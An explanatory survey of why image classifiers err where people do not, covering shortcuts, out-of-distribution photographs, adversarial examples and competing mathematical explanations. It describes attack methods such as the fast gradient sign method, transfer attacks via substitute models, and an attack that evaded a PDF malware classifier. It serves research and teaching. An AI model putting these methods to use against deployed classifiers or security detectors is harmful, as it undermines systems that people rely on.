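# Why computer vision makes errors people do not: statistical failure modes and physical adversarial examples

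## How an image classifier decides, and which of its errors people do not make

Computer vision is the field that builds systems to extract information from images, such as what a photograph shows, where a pedestrian is standing, or what is written on a road sign. Neural networks have dominated the field since about 2012. Engineers train these networks on large collections of labelled images rather than writing rules for recognising, say, a dog. The training procedure adjusts a network until its answers mostly match the labels, so the answers come to depend on whatever statistical regularities in those images go with each label. These networks score as well as people or better on some standard tests, but they fail on certain images that people interpret without difficulty.

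Most of the research concerns *classifiers*, which assign an image to one of a fixed list of categories. The best-known list belongs to ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose contest version has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images. An *object detector* finds objects in an image and gives each a position and a category. The detector that accompanies *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), a contest on wildlife photographs, produced up to 100 boxes per image, each with a confidence value. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text, so its answers need not come from any list. Mistakes are easiest to count when the list is fixed, which is one reason to start with classifiers.

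### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a table of numbers. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes it as an array of width by height by colour channel, with a whole number from 0 to 255 in each cell. An image from MNIST, a standard practice collection of handwritten digits, is a greyscale grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels, which is still small, contains about 155,000.

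The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products in many combinations, and replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer produces one score for each category. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Suppose a classifier has three categories and the scores are 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for ostrich. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier's answer is "dog" with 84% confidence.

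Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the *loss*. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, or J(X, y) = −log p(y | X) for an image X with label y. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a cat. The training procedure computes how the average loss over a batch of images would change with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

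Softmax divides all the probability among the listed categories. Unless the designers add a "none of these" category, even an image of nothing in particular has 100% probability spread over categories such as dogs, cats and ostriches.

### What training leaves open

A low average loss describes only the sample it was measured on. If new images come from the same source as the training images, there are good statistical reasons to expect similar results, and a held-out test set checks that expectation directly. Those reasons do not cover images from other sources. Even the small MNIST grid allows 256 to the power 784 different images, a number with almost 1,900 digits, and the MNIST training set contains 60,000 of them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, explain that where training examples are practically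 absent, a wrong score adds almost nothing to the training loss, so the score there can take almost any value. The score also does not measure how common such an input is, so high confidence does not mean that the image resembles anything in the training data.

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), Funke, Borowski and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used network, to tell closed outlines from open ones in black line drawings on a grey background. On new drawings generated the same way, the network was 99.95% accurate, compared with 88.39% for people. The researchers then tested it on altered drawings without further training. It remained accurate on curved outlines and drawings with extra edges, but its accuracy fell nearly to chance when the width or colour of the lines changed. People who saw white lines instead of black ones scored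 90.52%.

Photographs show the same effect, though less clearly. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected animal pictures from twenty automatic wildlife cameras and found that recognition generalised poorly to camera locations absent from the training data, with a larger drop for classifiers than for detectors. Work on the problem continues, and *WildIng* (2026) addresses the same kind of shift between the African savanna and the American southwest. Background is a likely cause. Cows tend to appear on green pasture, so using pasture to predict "cow" lowers the training loss, although pasture has nothing to do with being a cow. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change is usually called a *shortcut*. An image of a kind that is rare or absent in the training data is called *out-of-distribution*.

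### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training adjusts the classifier's weights while the images stay fixed. The same calculus can be applied to an image while the weights stay fixed, to compute how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number in the image changed slightly. Together, these slopes are the *gradient of the loss with respect to the image*. Someone who wants the classifier to fail can use the gradient to change the image so that the loss rises, as the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) does in a single step.

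An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it, while its correct label for people is meant to stay the same. Researchers limit the alteration to help keep that label unchanged. The *perturbation size*, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel value may change on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε at 8, a pixel of value 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in their main experiments because people perceive changes of that size as faint noise, if at all. Some papers measure the total or average change instead, so sizes from different papers often can't be compared directly.

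Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack made with access to them is a *white-box attack*, and one made without is a *black-box attack*. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model and attack that. Biggio and colleagues tested this on software that separates malicious PDF files from harmless ones. Their attacker knew the type of classifier and how it represented a file, but not its trained weights. She collected 100 sample files, obtained the target's labels for them, trained her own classifier on those labels and made files that fooled it. The real target missed these files almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it. The tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another is called *transfer*. It matters for security because few attackers will have the weights of the system they want to fool.

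### Altered, unusual and meaningless images

Attacks on learned classifiers began with spam, years before photographs became a concern. In a 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to design attacks. As a toy example, they altered a handwritten "3" so that the classifier read it as a "7". They limited the total change in grey level to 5,000, an average of about 6 steps per pixel, but did not require the change to be invisible. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

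*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, introduced image changes that people can hardly see but that make a classifier give the wrong label. It also coined the term "adversarial examples". The researchers searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximation. For every network and image they tried, it produced an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet, the leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identifies one of those images as a dog. The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out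 of 255.

In the same work by Szegedy and colleagues, networks withstood random noise much better than adversarial changes, which suggests that they were not simply fragile. When random noise made MNIST digits hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds the harmful directions. The researchers pictured low-probability "pockets" scattered close to ordinary images, but said they did not know how common these were.

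The researchers also tested transfer, meaning whether images altered to fool one network also fool another, and found a weaker effect than later retellings suggest. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Altered digits that fooled the first network every time fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the same alterations by a little over half raised the figure to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. It was surprising that two networks with no training images in common shared so many errors, because it means that the errors do not come only from the chance details of one training run.

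A classifier can also misclassify an unaltered photograph. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. In one series showing an alligator swimming, the classifier's answer changed between unrelated categories from frame to frame, and on other pictures of the animal it was "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". DenseNet-121, a standard classifier, got about 2% of the collection right, while such networks usually reach 90% or more on typical pictures of the same categories. Hendrycks and colleagues put the accuracy of people, in this case their own graduate students, at roughly 90%.

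The team had discarded every photograph that two versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly or came close to doing so. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained, and the team picked 80 by hand from a shortlist of those. The 2% therefore measures how reliably one network's failures carry over to another, not how often networks fail on unusual photographs in general. It was also measured on networks from 2019.

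Classifiers can also assign a category with high confidence to images that show no object at all. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images by artificial evolution. A program made random variations, kept whichever version got the highest confidence for some category, and repeated. For MNIST, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce patterns that look nothing like digits but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, images that started as pure static reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though static reached 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 categories. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.11%. Many of these contain a fragment of their category. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The network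 had learned only enough about baseballs to distinguish them from the other 999 categories. Adding a category for such images and retraining did not fix the problem in the MNIST network, since evolution soon found new images that fooled it.

### When an error counts as one that people would not make

Each of these cases depends on a comparison with people, and it is easy to make such a comparison unfair by accident. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone made the general point that two systems may perform differently because their abilities differ or because the test suits one of them better. People and models should at least be tested on the same images, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends. Four further conditions matter for image recognition.

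People's accuracy at classifying images depends on how long they see them, but a classifier has no equivalent of viewing time. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), crowd workers classified small images under time limits. Some complained that the pictures went by too fast. More time improved their accuracy, with diminishing gains, until they did about as well as workers in an earlier study without a limit. A short enough time limit can therefore make people look as error-prone as the model.

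People find it hard to sort images into a thousand categories. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two annotators trained themselves on the list but still had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. The second annotator failed on 24 images that the winning network of that year classified correctly, while the network failed on 8 that the annotator got right. Many human errors of this kind occur because people don't know or remember a category, rather than because they fail to see what is in the image. A short list can make the task too easy by giving the answer away. To control for this in *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), a test on video from body-worn cameras, the same model answers the same multiple-choice questions with and without the video. When respondents had to answer freely, two people scored on average about 24 percentage points above the upper bound on the score of Astra,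 a current vision-language model.

*Image resolution and cropping.* In 2016, Ullman and colleagues reported that people's ability to recognise an object drops sharply when a small image crop is made slightly smaller. The share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average, compared with a drop of 0.14 for machine vision, and they concluded that people use features which the models lack. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network to find crops at the limit of what it could recognise, and the network's drop was 0.99. The reported difference between human and machine vision was due in large part to whether people or a network had been used to select the crops.

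A classifier's answer is only wrong if people agree on what is right, and for ImageNet they often do not. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found 150 images out of 10,000 for which no annotator chose the official label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that experts checking ImageNet labels disagreed at first on 23% of the images. They eventually found fault with 16% of the labels that an automatic screen had passed as sound, in some cases because two labels fit equally well. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that human raters reviewed the supposed mistakes of good classifiers and judged a significant fraction of them to be correct.

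Collections of hard images are especially prone to wrong labels, because a wrong label makes an image hard to classify correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. For ImageNet-A, an estimate based on automatic judges was 43%, but its range of 16% to 70% is too wide to be of much use. The upper part of that range is hard to reconcile with graduate students matching the labels 90% of the time, but even 16% would mean that some of the answers counted as classifier errors on ImageNet-A are not errors.

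Adversarial examples avoid much of this problem because the original image serves as a control. The classifier labeled it correctly at the same resolution and with the same list of options, then gave a wrong answer after the image was changed. Researchers must still show that people's answers stay the same, and Szegedy and colleagues relied on looking at the pictures to establish this.

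## Mathematical explanations of why small changes flip a classifier's answer

Researchers have not settled on a mathematical explanation of adversarial examples. Most of the competing explanations are calculations or theorems that hold for simplified data, so the dispute is largely about whether photographs satisfy their assumptions. A good explanation also has to be consistent with the fact that people usually classify the same altered images correctly.

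### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, argues that networks make these errors because they behave too much like linear functions, which only multiply inputs by fixed weights and add the results. Earlier explanations had blamed the highly curved functions that deep networks can compute, and Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets among ordinary images.

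A linear classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the products to get a score, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Someone who can change each pixel value by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each change raises the score by ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight, so the total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a given ε and m, the increase is therefore proportional to the number of pixels.

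Random noise of the same size changes the score much less. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by ε, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical change in the score is ε·m·√n. The aligned change is therefore √n times as effective. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers, which makes the aligned change about 388 times as effective.

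Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 1/255. The aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or 5.9, while random noise typically moves it by 0.015. If the score is the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores that go into softmax, the aligned change multiplies the odds of "cat" over "dog" by about 366, while the noise typically changes them by about 1.5%. Weights of equal size give the attacker the largest advantage over noise. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, the aligned change would move the score about 310 times as far as noise does, instead of 388 times, which is still enough to account for the large gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between noise and adversarial changes.

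### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a straight-line approximation may be good enough. The gradient of the loss then plays the part of the weights. This gives the *fast gradient sign method*, which adds to the image the change

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, x is the image and y its correct label. The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

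In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda correctly but labelled the altered copy "gibbon". The two pictures look identical to people. The value of ε was 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to one step out of 255.

For a linear classifier the method is exact. When the researchers tried it on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes to the digits were fairly large, with ε set to a quarter of the full range from black to white. The researchers argued that this was acceptable because each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits.

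The researchers also tested a network built from radial basis functions, units that respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, so their output does not keep rising in a straight line. The network still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, which supports the linear account. However, such units generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deep versions well. This led them to suspect a trade-off between making a network easy to train and making it hard to fool.

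The linear view also suggests why a change made to fool one network often fools another. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one network's weights roughly lines up with another's. When a deep network and a shallow linear one both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, since an attack on only one of them still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%.

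Linearity can't fully explain these errors, though. If the loss rose in a straight line, one step along the gradient would do as much damage as any other attack of the same size. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the single-step method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for values of ε, the permitted change, from 2 to 32. A sixteenfold increase in ε therefore added almost no errors, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that rises steadily.

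### Weak features that together are accurate

The linear argument takes the weights as given and does not explain why training would spread them over thousands of pixels in patterns that mean nothing to people. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a data set on which spreading the weights this way gives the highest accuracy.

Each example in their model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1, where η is a small positive number (unrelated to the image change η above).

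With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.04, any one feature predicts the label correctly only 51.6% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. If an adversary shifts every weak feature by 0.08 against the label, a small fraction of each feature's natural variation, the mean becomes −0.04 times the label and the classifier is right only about 3 times in 100,000.

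The researchers proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack, so 99% ordinary accuracy allows at most 19% under attack. In 5% of natural examples, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones, and the weak ones are right. A classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. The attack reverses the weak features, so 95% of examples now show the same contradiction, but with the strong feature right. The classifier gets at most a fifth of these correct, or 19% of all examples.

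A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. In this model, a standard linear method finds the accurate but fragile solution when it minimises the ordinary loss, and the robust solution when it minimises the loss under attack. More data does not help, because the fragile solution is more accurate when there is no attack. Any classifier trained on such data will also rely on the same weak features, so adversarial examples will transfer between classifiers.

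One objection is that Tsipras and colleagues built their conclusion into the model. They made the strong feature wrong 5% of the time, which ruled out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yet people seem to classify photographs accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They also argued that even where a perfect robust solution exists, ordinary training may still produce a classifier that relies on brittle features.

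Some measurements fit the model. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones. This correlation is weak support because the models differ in many ways. Later experiments looked for such features, called *non-robust features*, in real photographs.

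### The geometry of many dimensions

Another group of explanations relies only on the geometry of the space of possible images, not on what the classifier has learned. Their main tool is the isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) introduces it with flat shapes. Of all shapes with a given area, the disc gains the least area from a thin border. In many dimensions, even the most compact shape gains an enormous amount. Half of an ordinary sphere of radius 1, plus a border 0.2 wide, covers about 60% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, a half plus the same border covers all but about 0.0004% of it.

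Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task they could analyse completely. Points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with a common centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere each point belongs to. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. A gradient search restricted to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

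By their theorem, if any classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so in 500 dimensions the nearest error is on average no more than about 0.10 away. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit. On this view, a few ordinary errors in a space with many dimensions are enough to produce adversarial examples, without any special flaw in the classifier.

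The theorem ties robustness to the error rate but does not make robustness impossible. A simple network with unlimited training data reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust and nearly perfect classifier for the spheres, built from the distances between data points.

Gilmer and colleagues themselves supplied the main evidence against applying the result to real images. Unlike points on a sphere, MNIST digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. The team constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The network could therefore have been about five times as robust without being more accurate, so something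 other than geometry made it fragile.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked with a more realistic space, a cube in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Take any classifier and any category to which it assigns at most half of the cube. Then, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

a random image from the category either gets a wrong label already or lies within distance ε of an image that gets a different label. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. U measures how concentrated the category is, as its highest density relative to an even spread over the whole cube.

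The strength of the guarantee depends on U. At ε = 10, which in a 224 by 224 colour image means a typical change of less than 7 steps out of 255 per pixel value, the guarantee has some force if U is below about 10²⁷⁴. Even a category spread evenly over a box half as wide as the cube in every direction would far exceed that, with a U of 2 to the power 150,528, a number with more than 45,000 digits. The guarantee would then begin only at typical changes of about 85 steps, which anyone would notice. Photographs are probably more concentrated still, since neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other. If the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel, as it does in most experiments, the guarantee on the cube is even weaker, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge.

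They also concluded that the complexity of images matters more than their number of dimensions. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions but no new content, and they proved that it leaves the best possible robustness, measured per pixel, unchanged. Ordinary classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were much easier to fool, but the researchers attributed this to the training. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 dimensions, was far more vulnerable than one for digits enlarged to 3,136. These results also limit what we can conclude from the factor of 388 above, because a larger image usually gives the classifier more legitimate evidence as well as extending the attacker's reach.

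*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes geometric bounds that hold even for a classifier with no ordinary errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples, so at least some of the sensitivity can arise without features learned from data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

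### Too few examples or too few parameters

Robust classifiers may exist, but training may have too little data to find them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, in a simple data model, learning to classify robustly can take far more examples than learning to classify well. The proof holds for every training method and every type of model. In the case usually quoted, where each category is a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions, the number of examples needed grows by a factor proportional to √d. An ordinary classifier only needs weights that point roughly the right way, because small errors in them cancel out on natural inputs, but an adversary can change an input so that those errors add up.

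This account has some support in practice. Salvatore and colleagues link it to the success of defences that add synthetic images to the training set. But the theorem applies only to clouds of data points with a mathematically convenient shape, and it gives a requirement for robust learning without predicting how ordinary training will behave with more data. CLIP is still vulnerable despite being trained on a massive collection of images with text. In the mathematical model of Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary classifier would remain fragile even with infinite data.

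*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates a model's fragility to its size. It measures fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions with error below the level of noise in the labels, then L must be at least √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithms. Keeping L small therefore takes roughly nd parameters, although roughly n are enough to fit the data.

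The proof again relies on isoperimetry. In high dimensions, a function with gentle slopes is nearly constant over almost all of the data, so it is unlikely to match the random noise in the labels. For one fixed function, the chance of a match shrinks exponentially with nd/L². The number of functions a model can represent grows exponentially with its number of parameters, p, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least comparable to nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law.

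For ImageNet, n times d is almost 200 billion, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so √(nd/p) is about 88. The version of the bound in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) divides this by at least 512, leaving less than 0.2, which is too small to force the network to be fragile. The law is therefore more useful for describing how the required network size grows than for judging any given network. It also assumes noisy labels and data that satisfy isoperimetry, although *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without the second assumption.

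The more basic objection is that the theorem shows a model must be large to be smooth, but doesn't guarantee that a large enough model will be smooth if its training doesn't reward smoothness. A steep slope somewhere in the space of inputs also doesn't mean that ordinary photographs lie near it.

### Many features in the same neurons

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for an explanation inside the network instead. A layer with d neurons can have at most d directions at right angles to each other, but the network may have many more features to represent. It can fit them in by giving features overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. This causes little trouble on natural images, because only a few features are active at a time.

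The drawback is that features interfere with each other. When the network reads off feature j, it gets that feature's own activity plus a little of every other active feature, in proportion to how much their directions overlap. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. Activating each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for feature j, even though feature j is absent. This is the linear argument applied to features inside the network instead of pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the false activity in one layer becomes input to the next, where an attacker can exploit interference again, so errors build up through the network.

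Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a toy task in which each input holds some amount of evidence for every class and the correct label is the class with the most, so they could check that an attack had left the correct label unchanged. With as many hidden units as classes, the network represented the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer units than classes, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the theory predicted (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). The failure of all 1,000 attacks is better evidence than this match, because the network is linear and the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which an attack of this type more or less follows anyway.

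They also measured how often attacks transferred between networks trained from different starting points. When the inputs were statistically independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

On real images the evidence is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, to classify the ten CIFAR-10 categories. When the last layer before the answer was limited to two dimensions, the overlaps between categories predicted the structure of successful attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, so overlap in that layer explained little about how the attacks worked. The ten-dimensional networks were more accurate, at 89.3%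 against 58.7%, but attacks succeeded on both. Heavier regularisation, a common training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without forcing the categories into fewer dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the primary cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes their view as a broader interpretation from a workshop-track preprint. That caution seems right until someone measures superposition throughout a large, accurate network.

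### Whether the same arguments apply to people

The geometric theorems hold for every possible classifier, including a person sorting pictures into dogs and other things. The human retina has far more receptors than a 224 by 224 image has numbers, so if high dimension alone caused adversarial examples, people should be at least as easy to fool.

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues can also be applied to people. Dog pictures fill far less than half of the space of possible images, nearly all of which is static. If the theorem's guarantee were strong for photographs, a faint change could therefore turn almost any photograph of a dog into an image that people no longer see as a dog. As far as anyone knows, that is false, so photographs are probably too concentrated for the guarantee to apply. This is uncertain because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so searches for such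 changes have been far weaker for people than for networks.

The sample-size and model-size results are compatible with human robustness. People see moving images for years, and a brain has far more connections than ResNet-50 has parameters, so people may well meet both requirements. But meeting them does not guarantee robustness, so the results do little to explain why people are robust.

Accounts based on features do better because they allow two accurate classifiers to rely on different things. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, someone who uses only the strong feature is unaffected by the attack but slightly less accurate on natural examples. Under the superposition account, an attack fitted to one arrangement of features should have little effect on a system with a different arrangement, as in the toy networks where 5% of attacks transferred. But neither account explains why people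 would rely on strong features, or why they would be safe from an attack fitted to their own arrangement.

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the difference between people and machines directly. For each category, they estimated how many dimensions are spanned by the set of images that a network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence. They collected samples by starting from random static and following the gradient until the network was confident. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the sets spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a single category spanned about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so on this account there is always an image close to a photograph of a dog that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack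 had lower-dimensional sets, though even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions.

This geometric explanation treats dimension as a property of what the network has learned, so it need not apply to people. Its evidence has two weaknesses. First, the human side of the comparison comes from collections of photographs, not tests on people, who also recognise dogs in drawings, cartoons and noisy pictures. Second, the sampling method partly builds in the result. If a network becomes confident after a short step from static, the samples will be almost as varied as static, which spreads over every dimension. The high dimension and the short distance are then largely the same finding measured in two ways, and neither shows which causes the other.

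## Experiments on which image features classifiers rely on

Tsipras and colleagues constructed data in which thousands of weak features together predict the label almost perfectly, but a small change to the input reverses all of them. Researchers have tested whether photographs contain such features, mostly by changing the images or labels that a network learns from and measuring what it learns, or by removing a familiar cue from the test images and counting the errors.

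### Training a network on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) carried out the best-known test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary changes every image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but the adversary can push its average below zero, so that it tends to point to the wrong label. The weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues fit this definition.

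The researchers first trained a ResNet-50 with standard methods on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. For each training photograph, they then picked a target category and changed the image in 100 small gradient steps that made the network more confident in the target. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they limited the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, to 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, this changes each number by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then replaced the photograph's label with the target. To a person, an image in the new training set might look like an ordinary picture of a bird labeled "cat".

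In one version of the set, the target labels were random, so the visible content of a picture had almost no relation to its label. In the other, each category received the label of the next one on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". The second version is a harder test because a network that learned from it to recognise birds by their wings and beaks would call every bird in the ordinary test set a cat and score close to zero.

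New networks trained only on these images still classified many ordinary test photographs correctly. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on shifted labels, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original set. The networks must have learned something from the small changes that also helps to classify unaltered photographs. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, accuracy was higher, at 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for shifted labels. However, 118 of the 203 original categories in it are dogs, so dogs probably account for more than half of each average.

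As a control, the researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 sets using changes computed on an adversarially trained network, one trained on adversarial examples generated against it. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so the changes should not add many of them. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for shifted labels. The network trained on the shifted control set had learned the wrong labels from the visible content, and gave the shifted label to 65.5% of test photographs, compared with 16.2% in the main experiment.

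Two initially sceptical researchers independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated it on five sets of medical images and reached the conclusion in its title.

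Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. To replace each photograph, they adjusted an unrelated one until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under an attack with the same limit of 0.5, the network still classified 21.9% of test images correctly, compared with 0% after ordinary training on the original photographs and 70.9% after adversarial training. Because changing only the data made the network more robust, the training method alone cannot explain the fragility.

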